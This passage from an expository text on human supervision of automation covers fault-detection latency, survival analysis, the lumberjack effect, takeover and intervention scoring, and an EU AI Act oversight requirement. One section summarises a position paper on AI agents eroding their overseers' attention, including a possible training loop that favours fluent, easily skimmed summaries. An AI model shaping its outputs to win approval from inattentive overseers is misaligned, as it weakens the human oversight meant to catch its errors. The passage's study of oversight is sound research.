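The log should record the time of the first response separately from the time of the first correct response, because a quick response can be wrong. In a 1968 autopilot study that Gawron describes, Vreuls and colleagues found that some pilots misidentified which axis of control had failed, and some disengaged the wrong axis.

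### Faults that nobody detects

A missed fault has no latency, so average latency over the detected faults leaves out the worst failures. In another constructed example, two groups each face ten faults with a limit of 60 seconds. Group A detects eight, at 12, 18, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50 seconds. Group B detects four, at 10, 12, 15 and 20 seconds.

The average time to detect a fault, excluding misses, is 28.8 seconds in group A and 14.3 seconds in group B, which makes B look twice as fast even though it missed six of the ten faults. If each miss counts as 60 seconds, the averages become 35.0 seconds for A and 41.7 seconds for B, so A is faster.

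The second pair of averages is better, but it depends on the limit. If the trial had stopped at 30 seconds, with each miss counted as 30, group A would average 25.5 seconds and group B 23.7, and B would be ahead again. The experimenter should therefore report the figure of 35.0 as the average time that a fault went unnoticed during the first 60 seconds. It does not estimate how long group A takes to detect a fault, because nobody knows when, if ever, the group would have found the other two.

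Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as the time until a patient dies or a machine breaks, deals with this more generally. It treats a missed fault as right-censored, which *survAIval* (2023) explains as a case where observation ends before the event has happened. The experimenter knows only that detection would have taken more than 60 seconds. A survival curve then shows the share of faults still undetected at each moment:

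| Seconds since fault became observable | Undetected, group A | Undetected, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 20 | 70% | 60% |
| 30 | 50% | 60% |
| 40 | 30% | 60% |
| 50 | 20% | 60% |
| 60 | 20% | 60% |

The curves cross between 25 and 30 seconds. Group B catches a fault quickly or not at all, while group A starts more slowly but keeps finding more. Group A takes 30 seconds to detect half of its faults, and group B never detects half. The better pattern depends on how soon the damage occurs. With only ten faults per group, the difference between eight detections and four could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.17, even if every fault is independent).

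Some trials end early, for example because the simulator crashes. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each trial for as long as it lasts:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of faults that operators detect at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still undetected and under observation just before $t_i$. Suppose that one of group B's six missed faults came in a trial that crashed at 18 seconds. By then 70% of the faults were undetected, and six were still under observation when someone detected one at 20 seconds. The estimated share still undetected at 20 seconds is 0.70 × 5/6, about 58%.

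This works only if the trials that end early would otherwise have gone like the rest. That assumption can be doubtful, as in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which follows 2,031 events in which a driver took over from the automation, to see when the conflict with the car ahead ended. In 772 of them, the recording lost track of the car ahead before the conflict ended, which may have been more likely in some kinds of conflict than others. In the web shop, an operator who adds servers because pages are slow may remove the symptom before anyone finds the jammed sensor. Such operators were at least watching the pages, so treating their trials as random losses would bias the curve.

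Researchers often use Cox regression to compare groups while adjusting for differences such as experience. It estimates the factor by which an explanation multiplies the rate at which operators detect faults they have not yet found. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) applies it to drivers' reaction times, but codes every reaction slower than 3.55 seconds as though it had not occurred. This discards information, because a driver who reacts after four seconds has still reacted. The basic model also assumes that the factor stays constant over time, which can't be true for groups A and B. When curves cross, it is safer to compare the share of faults detected by a time chosen in advance, or the average time that faults go unnoticed, counted up to the time limit.

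Latencies from the same operator tend to be similar, so these models also need a term for each operator, as the model for d′ does. A survival curve covers only faulty adaptations, so a group that objected to every change within five seconds would have a perfect curve. The false-alarm rate therefore has to appear beside it.

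## Why supervisors of automation notice failures late

An operator who is out of the loop needs time to work out what the automation is doing before correcting it. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms for this problem, and each should delay a different part of the operator's response.

| Mechanism | Where the delay should appear | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduced monitoring:** the operator checks reliable automation less often | Before the first look, and longer after a long run of correct behaviour | Prompt a check, or replace one by sounding reassuring |
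| **Passive processing:** the operator watches decisions instead of making them | Between looking and understanding | Supply the missing interpretation, if it is right and the operator thinks about it |
| **Changed feedback:** the automation hides cues that manual work would provide | Before there is anything to see, even for an attentive operator | Put the hidden cue on the screen |
| **Loss of skill:** the operator gets out of practice | Between understanding the fault and correcting it | Very little, apart from listing the steps |

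A long detection latency may have more than one cause, and the latency alone does not show which mechanisms were involved. This is another reason to log looks, doubts and actions separately.

### Whether controlling beats watching

Two research teams in the late 1970s tested whether people notice failures sooner when steering by hand than when watching an autopilot, as they should if automation puts them out of the loop. The teams got opposite results, which Gawron compares.

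Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no view outside. The pilots controlled both the lateral and longitudinal axes by hand, left both to the autopilot, or controlled one and left the other to the autopilot. On some landings, one axis failed. Pilots took longer to notice a failure on an axis they were controlling themselves, and they missed failures only on those axes.

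Kessel and Wickens used a simpler task, in which participants followed a moving target on a screen with a joystick or watched an automatic controller do it. The relationship between the control and its effect suddenly changed, and participants pressed a trigger when they noticed. Those using the joystick detected the change faster and more accurately. Kessel and Wickens thought these participants could feel the change through the joystick, so in a second experiment they removed its resistance. Detection did not get worse. This counts against that explanation, although people can still sense the position of a stick that offers no resistance.

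A later experiment by the same pair suggests that controllers and monitors do rely on different cues. Mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. Controllers got worse with the second tracking task but not with the arithmetic.

Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person notice a failure if it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. This explanation fits both results, since landing an aircraft blind takes far more effort than following a target. But Rouse suggested it after seeing the results, and neither experiment tested it.

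Someone who scaled the web shop's servers by hand would have to check traffic and page speed before each change, so they would probably notice a load reading that didn't fit. They might miss it if they had to do this for 40 services at once.

### Cues that the automation hides

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept steering against the resulting roll, so the aircraft stayed fairly level while it lost speed. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A pilot flying by hand would have had to push the controls further and further to one side, and might have looked for the cause.

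van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, tested this idea with 20 airline pilots in a simulator. They faced an engine failure and a build-up of ice, both by hand and with the autopilot on. The two modes did not differ significantly in detection time for the engine failure, and the difference for the ice was only marginal. However, pilots who rested their hands on the controls detected problems significantly sooner. They may have felt what the autopilot was doing, but they chose where to put their hands, so they may simply have been the more attentive pilots. With only 20 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the modes.

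Clearer evidence shows that the amount of visible disturbance affects whether and how quickly people notice a failure. In the 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot quietly stopped controlling the aircraft (18%), but only five of 216 in which it steered slowly off course (2%). Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice the quiet failures and 7.2 seconds for the drifts.

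A scaler can hide trouble in the same way as the 747's autopilot. Suppose a bad software release makes each order take 50% more computing. The scaler goes from six servers to nine, the load returns to 60% and pages stay fast. This is a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy. Nobody will see slow pages until the shop reaches its maximum number of servers. The explanation "Load is high, so adding three servers" would not help much, but "nine servers needed for traffic that needed six yesterday" would expose the problem hours earlier.

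Explanations are better suited to repairing changed feedback than the other three mechanisms, because the software can often supply the fact the operator lacks. The jammed sensor is a harder case because the scaler does not have the true load either.

### Reliable automation gets fewer looks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that people watch automation less closely when its reliability is steady. Their participants supervised an automated monitoring system alongside other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was substantially worse at detecting the system's failures. When supervising the system was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and its reliability made no difference.

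In work that Parasuraman and colleagues summarised in 1996, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an engine display sometimes showed malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they were responsible for the engines themselves, but less than 40% when an automated system was responsible and they only supervised it. Pilots did better under automation but still detected less than 60%.

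The role of the other tasks suggests that people were dividing their attention and not simply getting bored. That can be sensible when the automation is nearly always right, but it delays detection. If an operator checks the order counts at regular intervals and faults start at random moments, the average wait for the next check is half the interval. Checking every ten minutes instead of every two therefore adds four minutes to the average wait, which is most of the time between the shop's first faulty removal and its second.

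Given these results, operators in the web-shop trial need a second task, such as answering customers' messages. The trial's 40 minutes of correct operation should be long enough for monitoring to get worse, but an operator with nothing else to do will probably keep watching and catch the fault.

An explanation could make up for people looking infrequently if it drew their attention to the right adaptation at the right time, but research on diagnostic aids suggests that it may also discourage them from looking. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two earlier experiments in which a program diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system and recommended repairs. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of these participants had not checked it properly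 against the other information they could call up. People who had never seen the program fail were especially likely to skip the checks.

Some participants had checked, though, and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that people could do this by discounting the evidence against the diagnosis or by looking at it without taking it in. An operator in the web shop could likewise open the order counts, see them rising, and still accept "load is 40%", so a reminder to look at the counts would not help.

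### Watching decisions instead of making them

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions in place of a specialist. When the system failed, people who had depended on it more took longer to make decisions themselves and had lower situation awareness. The loss was smaller for people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people observe decisions without working out what the information means.

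If so, giving people the conclusion should be less useful than making them take part in reaching it. Kerstholt and Passenier tested something close to this with 30 maritime students who dealt with disturbances in a simulated ship. One group received a fully automatic diagnosis. The other had to enter readings from the affected systems before their program gave advice. Both programs gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the automatic one. When the students later worked without the programs, those who had entered readings also approached problems in a more structured way.

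Explanations may have the same problem, because reading a reason is also passive. The experiment suggests that an operator might understand more if the scaler prompted the operator to enter the current page speed before it explained a removal. But entering readings also makes people look at them, so the students may have benefited from better monitoring as well as more active thinking.

Loss of skill is the hardest mechanism to study, because skills fade over months and most experiments last a few hours. These can show only that people struggle to take over. In an experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of the life-support aid. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended repairs, and the third carried them out once the student approved. Only students with the third version had trouble managing without help afterwards. They may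 have had less practice or been less aware of the system's state.

Poor awareness seems to be only part of the reason. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people recovered worse from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions, but that automating the choice of action raised their awareness. An explanation could improve an operator's answers to awareness questions during a freeze but leave them just as slow to restore the shop, because they have never switched off the scaler.

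### More automation, worse failures

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see whether these problems grow with the degree of automation. Automation can work at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree is higher if automation covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment once by degree of automation and once by results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (the rankings are opposite) to 1 (they are the same).

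| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The benefit is much better supported than the drawbacks. The p-values for the two drawbacks were 0.03 and 0.049 in one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10. The averages also measure how consistently results went in one direction, not how large the effects were, so a tau of −0.34 can't be converted into seconds of extra latency.

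Onnasch and colleagues found the most striking drop in performance after a breakdown where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that spanned this change, the average tau was −0.90. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a breakdown would be serious. The web shop's scaler does both itself. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, and Manzey was an author of both. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it checked its diagnoses for longer and coped better after it failed, although differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret.

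Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the four experiments that used other people and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. Their criticism is fair, but the evidence is missing partly because only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after the automation failed completely. It found no significant effect, though the trend was in the predicted direction (p = 0.14).

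Another of the four does offer some support. Sarter and Schroeder gave airline pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When its information was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and even worse if the aid also recommended what to do. The meta-analysis did not count this as a breakdown because the aid was still running.

### The nuclear simulator result

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported the stuck-valve study mentioned earlier, which tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator that reproduces a whole nuclear control room. A computer system helped the crews carry out operating procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of them manual. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. Workload and performance in dealing with the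 failure did not change significantly.

Three of the meta-analysis's four authors were among those who replied. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, had five objections:

- The valve had failed, and the procedure system had not. An aid that keeps working might well help people manage a fault in the plant.
- The awareness measure asked how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
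- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Endsley agreed with all but the first objection. She added that the operators rated the readings only at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. In her view, higher automation can raise awareness by freeing attention, at least until other tasks compete for it. She thought a checklist with no competing task was unlikely to put anyone out of the loop. She also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few contrary studies cannot refute it.

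In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still maintained that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work was lacking. They reanalysed performance with data from two more scenarios and again found no effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the power of this analysis at 94%, though power depends on the size of the effect one hopes to detect. They later pointed out that the crews had in fact been handling several problems at once, and that many did not learn to deal with the stuck valve even after encountering it before. They thought unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation could explain the operators' ratings.

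The critics are right about the awareness measure. Operators rated the importance of eight readings and earned credit for agreeing with experts. This is a useful test of their judgement of what mattered in the scenario, but it does not test whether they knew the plant's state when the valve stuck. The finding that awareness rose is therefore weak evidence about the kind of awareness that freeze probes measure. The performance results are harder to dismiss after the reanalysis, but they concern a plant fault during automated procedures and do not show how the crews would have coped if the procedure system had given them wrong instructions.

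Even taken at face value, the nuclear study weakens the evidence that automation reduces awareness more than the evidence that it worsens performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning score the study's awareness result as a tau of +1. Adding that to the 11 experiments in the meta-analysis would shrink the average from −0.29 to −0.19, which could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.17). Adding a zero for performance after a failure would move that average only from −0.34 to −0.30, and it would remain significant in a one-tailed test.

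It is well established that people who are busy with other tasks can become poor at catching the failures of consistently reliable automation. There is also moderate evidence, mostly from students, that people take over less well after a breakdown if the automation had been doing more of the work. The evidence that they do so because they have lost situation awareness is weaker. The size of the lumberjack effect is unknown for experts in realistic settings. Endsley attributed 58% of the 26 aviation accidents and incidents mentioned earlier to poor awareness or being out of the loop, so experts are clearly not immune. But a list of accidents leaves out the times when a crew noticed the problem soon enough to prevent one.

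### The same argument about AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the out-of-the-loop problem to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draws on existing research and does not report a new experiment. They contend that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires.

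In older experiments, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected automation failures poorly only when they had other tasks as well. People using an agent are usually in that position, because they are trying to get their own work done while supervising it. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for permission so often that people start approving without paying attention.

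Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that a simple autoscaler does not have. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next round of oversight worse. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not something researchers have observed from start to finish.

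They partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But an explanation works only if someone has the attention and judgement to examine it, and they think long use of agents erodes both. Explanations can also be wrong, or leave the overseer with a first impression that is never revised. They would add measures that demand some effort, such as having people record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.

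Another objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They also cite people's own reports of losing concentration, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Neither comes close to showing that overseers of agents miss more errors over time. That evidence could come from one of their proposals, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output during real work (a form of failure injection) and see whether the overseer catches them. If they are right, the same person should catch fewer planted errors of equal difficulty after months of overseeing agents than at the start.

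## Measuring the quality of an intervention

Suppose three operators all notice the faulty removal in the web shop 46 minutes into the trial, so their detection latencies are identical. One blames the payment provider and restarts the payment service, so the shop stays overloaded. Another suspects the sensor but spends six minutes asking colleagues about it, and in that time the scaler removes a third server. The third operator switches off removals, adds servers and gets the pages back to normal within two minutes, but has also reversed four sound removals earlier in the session.

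To tell these operators apart, the experimenter has to score several parts of the intervention:

| Part | Measure in the web shop |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Whether the first cause the operator names is the jammed sensor |
| Choice of action | Points against a list of good actions that experts wrote before the trial |
| Timing | Time from the fault becoming observable to the first correct action |
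| Harm remaining | Requests dropped despite the operator's action |
| Recovery | Time until pages are back to normal speed and stay there |
| Needless interventions | Number and cost of sound adaptations the operator reversed |
| Checking the result | Whether the operator looked at page speed and the number of servers after acting |

A good result on one part does not guarantee good results on the others. For example, a late diagnosis should count against an operator only if it prolonged the harm.

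Measures of recovery should also cover the safety margin it leaves, as well as its speed. In *Situation Awareness, Scenarios, and Secondary Tasks* (2016), Gibson, Lee and colleagues recommend measuring safety margin for automated vehicles because standard measures, such as how much the car wanders in its lane, are of limited use. The shop's equivalent is spare capacity. Going back to six servers gets pages loading again, but an 18% rise in traffic would overload them again. Nine servers could absorb a rise of 76%.

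### How driving researchers score a takeover

Driving researchers have the most experience with this problem, because some automated cars ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Two of their measures are:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap to the obstacle}}{\text{closing speed}} \qquad\qquad a_\text{resulting} = \sqrt{a_\text{longitudinal}^2 + a_\text{lateral}^2}$$

*Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) measured the lowest time to collision and the highest resulting acceleration between the takeover request and the end of the lane change. It also measured the highest jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

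These numbers need thresholds, and researchers disagree about where to set them. A driver 40 metres from a stopped car and travelling at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) reports proposed limits for a critical situation ranging from one second to four. For acceleration, *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* cites a criterion under which a takeover is unsatisfactory if the combined maximum of longitudinal and lateral acceleration exceeds 11 m/s², slightly more than the acceleration of gravity. If the two maxima can come from different moments, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² and later swerves at 8 m/s² will fail with a combined value of 11.3, even if the car's acceleration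 never reached that figure.

The measures can also conflict. Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, which describes this disagreement, identifies 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and finds no generally accepted criterion. Speed and cost conflict similarly in the web shop, where an operator who adds 50 servers will restore the pages quickly but at excessive cost.

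A faster takeover is not always a better one. Naujoks and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers with more time available reacted later but with lower accelerations. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study in which situation awareness helped predict how quickly drivers responded, particularly for reflexive responses. Spare capacity, the attention a driver has left over, had more influence on predictions of takeover quality. These predictive relationships may not be causal, but they suggest that an explanation that raises awareness by taking up attention might make operators faster without improving their corrections.

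### One rating for the whole takeover

Several composite scores try to avoid depending on a single number, and *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) names three of them. One is the take-over controllability rating, or TOC-Rating, which Naujoks and colleagues developed. Trained raters watch a video of the takeover and look for the most serious kind of problem first:

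| Rating | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| 10 | A collision, the car leaving the road, or loss of control |
| 7–9 | Danger to the driver or others, up to a near crash at 9 |
| 4–6 | A driving error, such as braking too late or changing lanes without checking the mirror |
| 2–3 | An imprecision, such as jerky steering or taking over with one hand |
| 1 | None of these |

Within each band, the rater chooses a number based on the number and severity of problems. Many imprecisions can raise the rating to between 4 and 6. Before rating, all raters receive an "ideal solution" for the situation, such as an early lane change, and a definition of when the takeover ends.

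A missing mirror check counts as an error even if the lane is empty, although the rater can treat it as less serious. The same rule would suit the web shop, where an operator who adds servers and never looks at the pages again would have made an error even if the repair works.

Raters agree reasonably well. Naujoks and colleagues used weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Five raters working with an early version averaged 0.44 on the ten-point scale. After revisions, two of them reached 0.88 on the five bands, but they were rating the same 45 videos again. Three other raters reached 0.67 on the five bands with 66 new takeovers, which is a better guide to how well raters agree. Even so, their ratings differed by more than three points for six of the takeovers.

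As evidence that the scale is valid, Naujoks and colleagues report that ratings correlated with the car's maximum lateral acceleration (*r* = 0.67). The correlation with the time until drivers put a hand on the wheel was only 0.22 and not significant. The raters evidently responded to violent swerving, which they could see in the videos. These correlations do not show whether a bad rating also predicts accidents on the road.

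The rating also covers the driver, the car and the situation together. A driver who has no time to do more than brake hard is still marked as making an error. This helps in deciding whether a car is safe to sell, but it makes the score a poor measure of the driver's skill. In a trial of explanations, the experimenter can avoid this problem by giving both groups the same fault.

Naujoks and colleagues blurred the part of the video that showed what drivers had been doing before the takeover, so that raters could not tell which experimental group a driver was in. Raters in the web-shop trial should likewise not see the explanations. A rater who has just read "load is 40%, unchanged for five minutes" may judge an operator who missed the fault more harshly.

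### Going back to manual control

Return-to-manual performance is how well people do a task by hand after automation has been doing it for them. In air traffic control, researchers have measured it by how accurately and quickly controllers spot aircraft on course to come too close to each other.

A score after the automation stops is hard to interpret without a score from before it started. Manzey and colleagues had both in their experiment with the simulated life-support system. Students worked by hand in the first 40-minute block, with an automated aid in the next three, and by hand again in the fifth. The researchers compared the fifth block with the first on three measures:

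- **Correct diagnoses:** the percentage of faults for which the student's first repair order was right.
- **Fault identification time:** the seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order.
- **Out-of-target error:** the seconds that oxygen was outside its safe range while a fault was present.

The type of aid made no significant difference to how the first two measures changed. Whichever aid they had used, students diagnosed faults about as accurately in the fifth block as in the first, and faster, probably because of practice. The problem mentioned earlier, among students whose aid had carried out the repairs, appeared in out-of-target error, which rose slightly for them but fell considerably for the others (F(1, 38) = 4.46, p < 0.05). The evidence is fairly weak, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on combining two of the groups. But an experimenter who had scored only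 diagnosis would have found no sign of the problem.

Out-of-target error measures harm directly, but it does not separate the operator's work from the automation's. While the aids were running, oxygen was out of range for 103 seconds with the aid that carried out repairs and for about 140 seconds with the other two. The repair aid helped control the oxygen, so the students using it did not necessarily perform better.

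The same experiment shows why a log of checks should record more than which screens people opened. Near the end of the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a log of opened screens alone would have shown that they made a complete check. But the 18 spent significantly less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. In the web shop, the log should include how long the operator looked at page speed after acting, and what the operator did if the pages were still slow.

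The life-support simulator also had a warning light that turned green when a repair was correct. The web shop has no such light, so its operators have to judge for themselves whether the fault is over. Checking is therefore a more important part of their score.

### Points for following an expert's solution

Nuclear researchers often let experts define good performance. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues describe one such system, the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008). Before the trial, process experts work out the best solution to each scenario and break it into items. During the trial, an expert watches the operators and awards 0, 1, 2 or 3 points per item. The score is the plain average over *n* items:

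$$\text{OPAS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad p_i \in \{0, 1, 2, 3\}$$

Lau and colleagues used OPAS to compare three kinds of display with six licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. One kind, ecological displays, is based on an analysis of how the plant works and should help operators reason about unanticipated faults. The researchers scored performance before the first alarm (detection) separately from performance after it (mitigation). The ecological displays clearly improved detection in scenarios that written procedures did not cover. Differences elsewhere were negligible, including in mitigation of the same scenarios.

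An explanation could plausibly likewise help operators find a fault but not fix it. With only six crews, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in mitigation. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for workload, which the newer displays seemed to have reduced. If the displays helped partly by lowering workload, the adjustment removed part of their benefit. An experimenter who adjusts for workload should therefore report the unadjusted scores too.

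The plain average is the weakest part of OPAS. Suppose the web shop's list has five items: look at the order counts, name the sensor as the cause, switch off removals, add servers, and report the fault. An operator who does everything except switch off removals scores 2.4 out of 3, but the scaler removes the new servers within 15 seconds. Another who only switches off removals and adds servers scores 1.2, but the shop recovers. Experts could give the vital items more weight, but they would have to set the weights before seeing any results. They might also fail to anticipate a good solution that an operator finds.

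### Scoring the harm an operator averts

An alternative is to score what happens to the shop. The formula below is an illustration, not an established scale. It compares the harm with the operator (*H*<sub>operator</sub>) to the harm if nobody corrects the fault (*H*<sub>none</sub>) and the harm under the best available response (*H*<sub>best</sub>):

$$\text{harm averted} = \frac{H_\text{none} - H_\text{operator}}{H_\text{none} - H_\text{best}}$$

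If the shop would drop 1,000 requests with the fault uncorrected and 100 with the best possible intervention, but drops 400 with the operator's intervention, the score is (1,000 − 400)/(1,000 − 100) = 600/900, or 0.67. This means the operator prevented two-thirds of the preventable harm. A score of 0 means the operator prevented none of it, and a negative score means the operator made things worse.

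A simulator can supply *H*<sub>none</sub> by running a copy of the shop with the same traffic but no operator. This also solves the problem with out-of-target error, because anything the scaler corrects by itself also lowers *H*<sub>none</sub>, so the operator gets no credit for it.

The best response is harder to define. It should be something a well-trained person could do with the available screens and controls, allowing time to read and click. If it assumes that someone acts the instant the sensor jams, nobody can score 1. Both groups in a trial of explanations also need the same *H*<sub>best</sub> and the same starting point for latency.

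The score also depends on the period over which the experimenter counts harm. Imagine a simpler fault that drops 100 requests a minute until someone fixes it. The best response takes one minute and the operator takes four. Over ten minutes the score is 0.67, as above, but over 20 minutes it is (2,000 − 400)/(2,000 − 100), or 0.84, for the same behaviour. The experimenter has to choose the period in advance, and it should be long enough to reveal a repair that doesn't last.

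Mild faults can make the average misleading. Suppose the same operator meets another fault, for which the shop would drop 110 requests without correction and 100 with the best correction, but actually drops 120. The score for that fault is −1, which brings the average to −0.17, even though the operator kept a net 590 requests from being dropped across the two faults. Dividing the total harm prevented by the total that could have been prevented gives 590/910, or 0.65, which is much more sensible.

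Needless overrides then have to come off the score:

$$\text{net score} = \frac{\sum (H_\text{none} - H_\text{operator}) - \text{cost of needless overrides}}{\sum (H_\text{none} - H_\text{best})}$$

Reversing a sound decision to add servers causes dropped requests, which the formula can use directly. Reversing a sound decision to remove servers costs money, so the shop's owner has to set an exchange rate between server time and requests. If one server for one hour is worth 30 requests, keeping two unneeded servers for 90 minutes is equivalent to dropping 90 requests. Suppose the operator who scored 0.67 on the original fault also judged 20 sound adaptations and reversed two of them, each equivalent to 90 dropped requests. The net score is (600 − 180)/900, or 0.47.

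Even this may be too generous, because faults are usually far more common in a trial than in real work. If there were 200 sound adaptations for each fault and the operator behaved the same way, they would make 20 needless overrides at a cost of 1,800. The net score would be −1.33, and the shop would do better without an operator. The experimenter should therefore report the harm averted and the cost of overrides separately, so that others can combine them using their own fault rates.

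Operators who never notice a fault score 0 for it, so the harm-averted score mixes detection with intervention. Excluding them to isolate the intervention can reverse the result. Suppose 40% of operators without explanations catch the fault and average 0.8, while 60% of those with explanations catch it and average 0.7. Explanations look harmful among the operators who caught the fault, but the averages over all operators are 0.32 without explanations and 0.42 with them, so explanations helped. The additional operators who caught the fault with explanations may have been less skilled at fixing it.

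### Whether the operator could have acted

A low score might also reflect the controls. Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework for human oversight of AI separates monitoring from intervention and gives intervention two preconditions of its own. The first is capability, which means the overseer has the authority, skill, willingness and awareness to act, and coordinates with anyone who shares the job. The second is feasibility, which means a suitable action exists and is practical in the time available and at an acceptable cost. An operator without permission to switch off removals can only call someone who has it, so evaluators should not score that call as a poor choice.

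Experimenters can test capability separately by ending the session with an announced fault, telling every operator that the sensor has jammed and asking them to restore the shop. Those who fail lack the skill or the controls, and a better explanation of the scaler's decisions is unlikely to help them. Everyone takes part, so the comparison does not depend on who noticed the earlier fault.

The ability to intervene is also becoming a legal requirement in the EU. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems can detect anomalies, override or reverse outputs and stop the system safely. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

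Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to identify bad behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires them to correct errors and leave sound decisions unchanged, well enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone.

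The framework organises the problem, but its preconditions still need experimental tests. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

Distinguishing between the three helps in choosing measures. Takeover scales from driving mostly suit handovers, because the car has already alerted the driver. With the jammed sensor, the operator has to detect the error because the scaler never alerts them, so a takeover scale has to be used alongside d′ and latency. For synergy, a net score above 0 shows that the operator and the scaler together do better than the scaler alone. Showing that they also do better than the operator alone requires another group, who scale the shop by hand under the same traffic.

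## What explanations do to situation-awareness scores

Explanations usually help people answer questions about what automation is doing. There is much less evidence that they help people understand the world the automation is acting on. This difference matters in the web shop, where an operator can know exactly what the scaler's estimates are without knowing that its sensor has jammed.

### Two frameworks for matching explanations to levels

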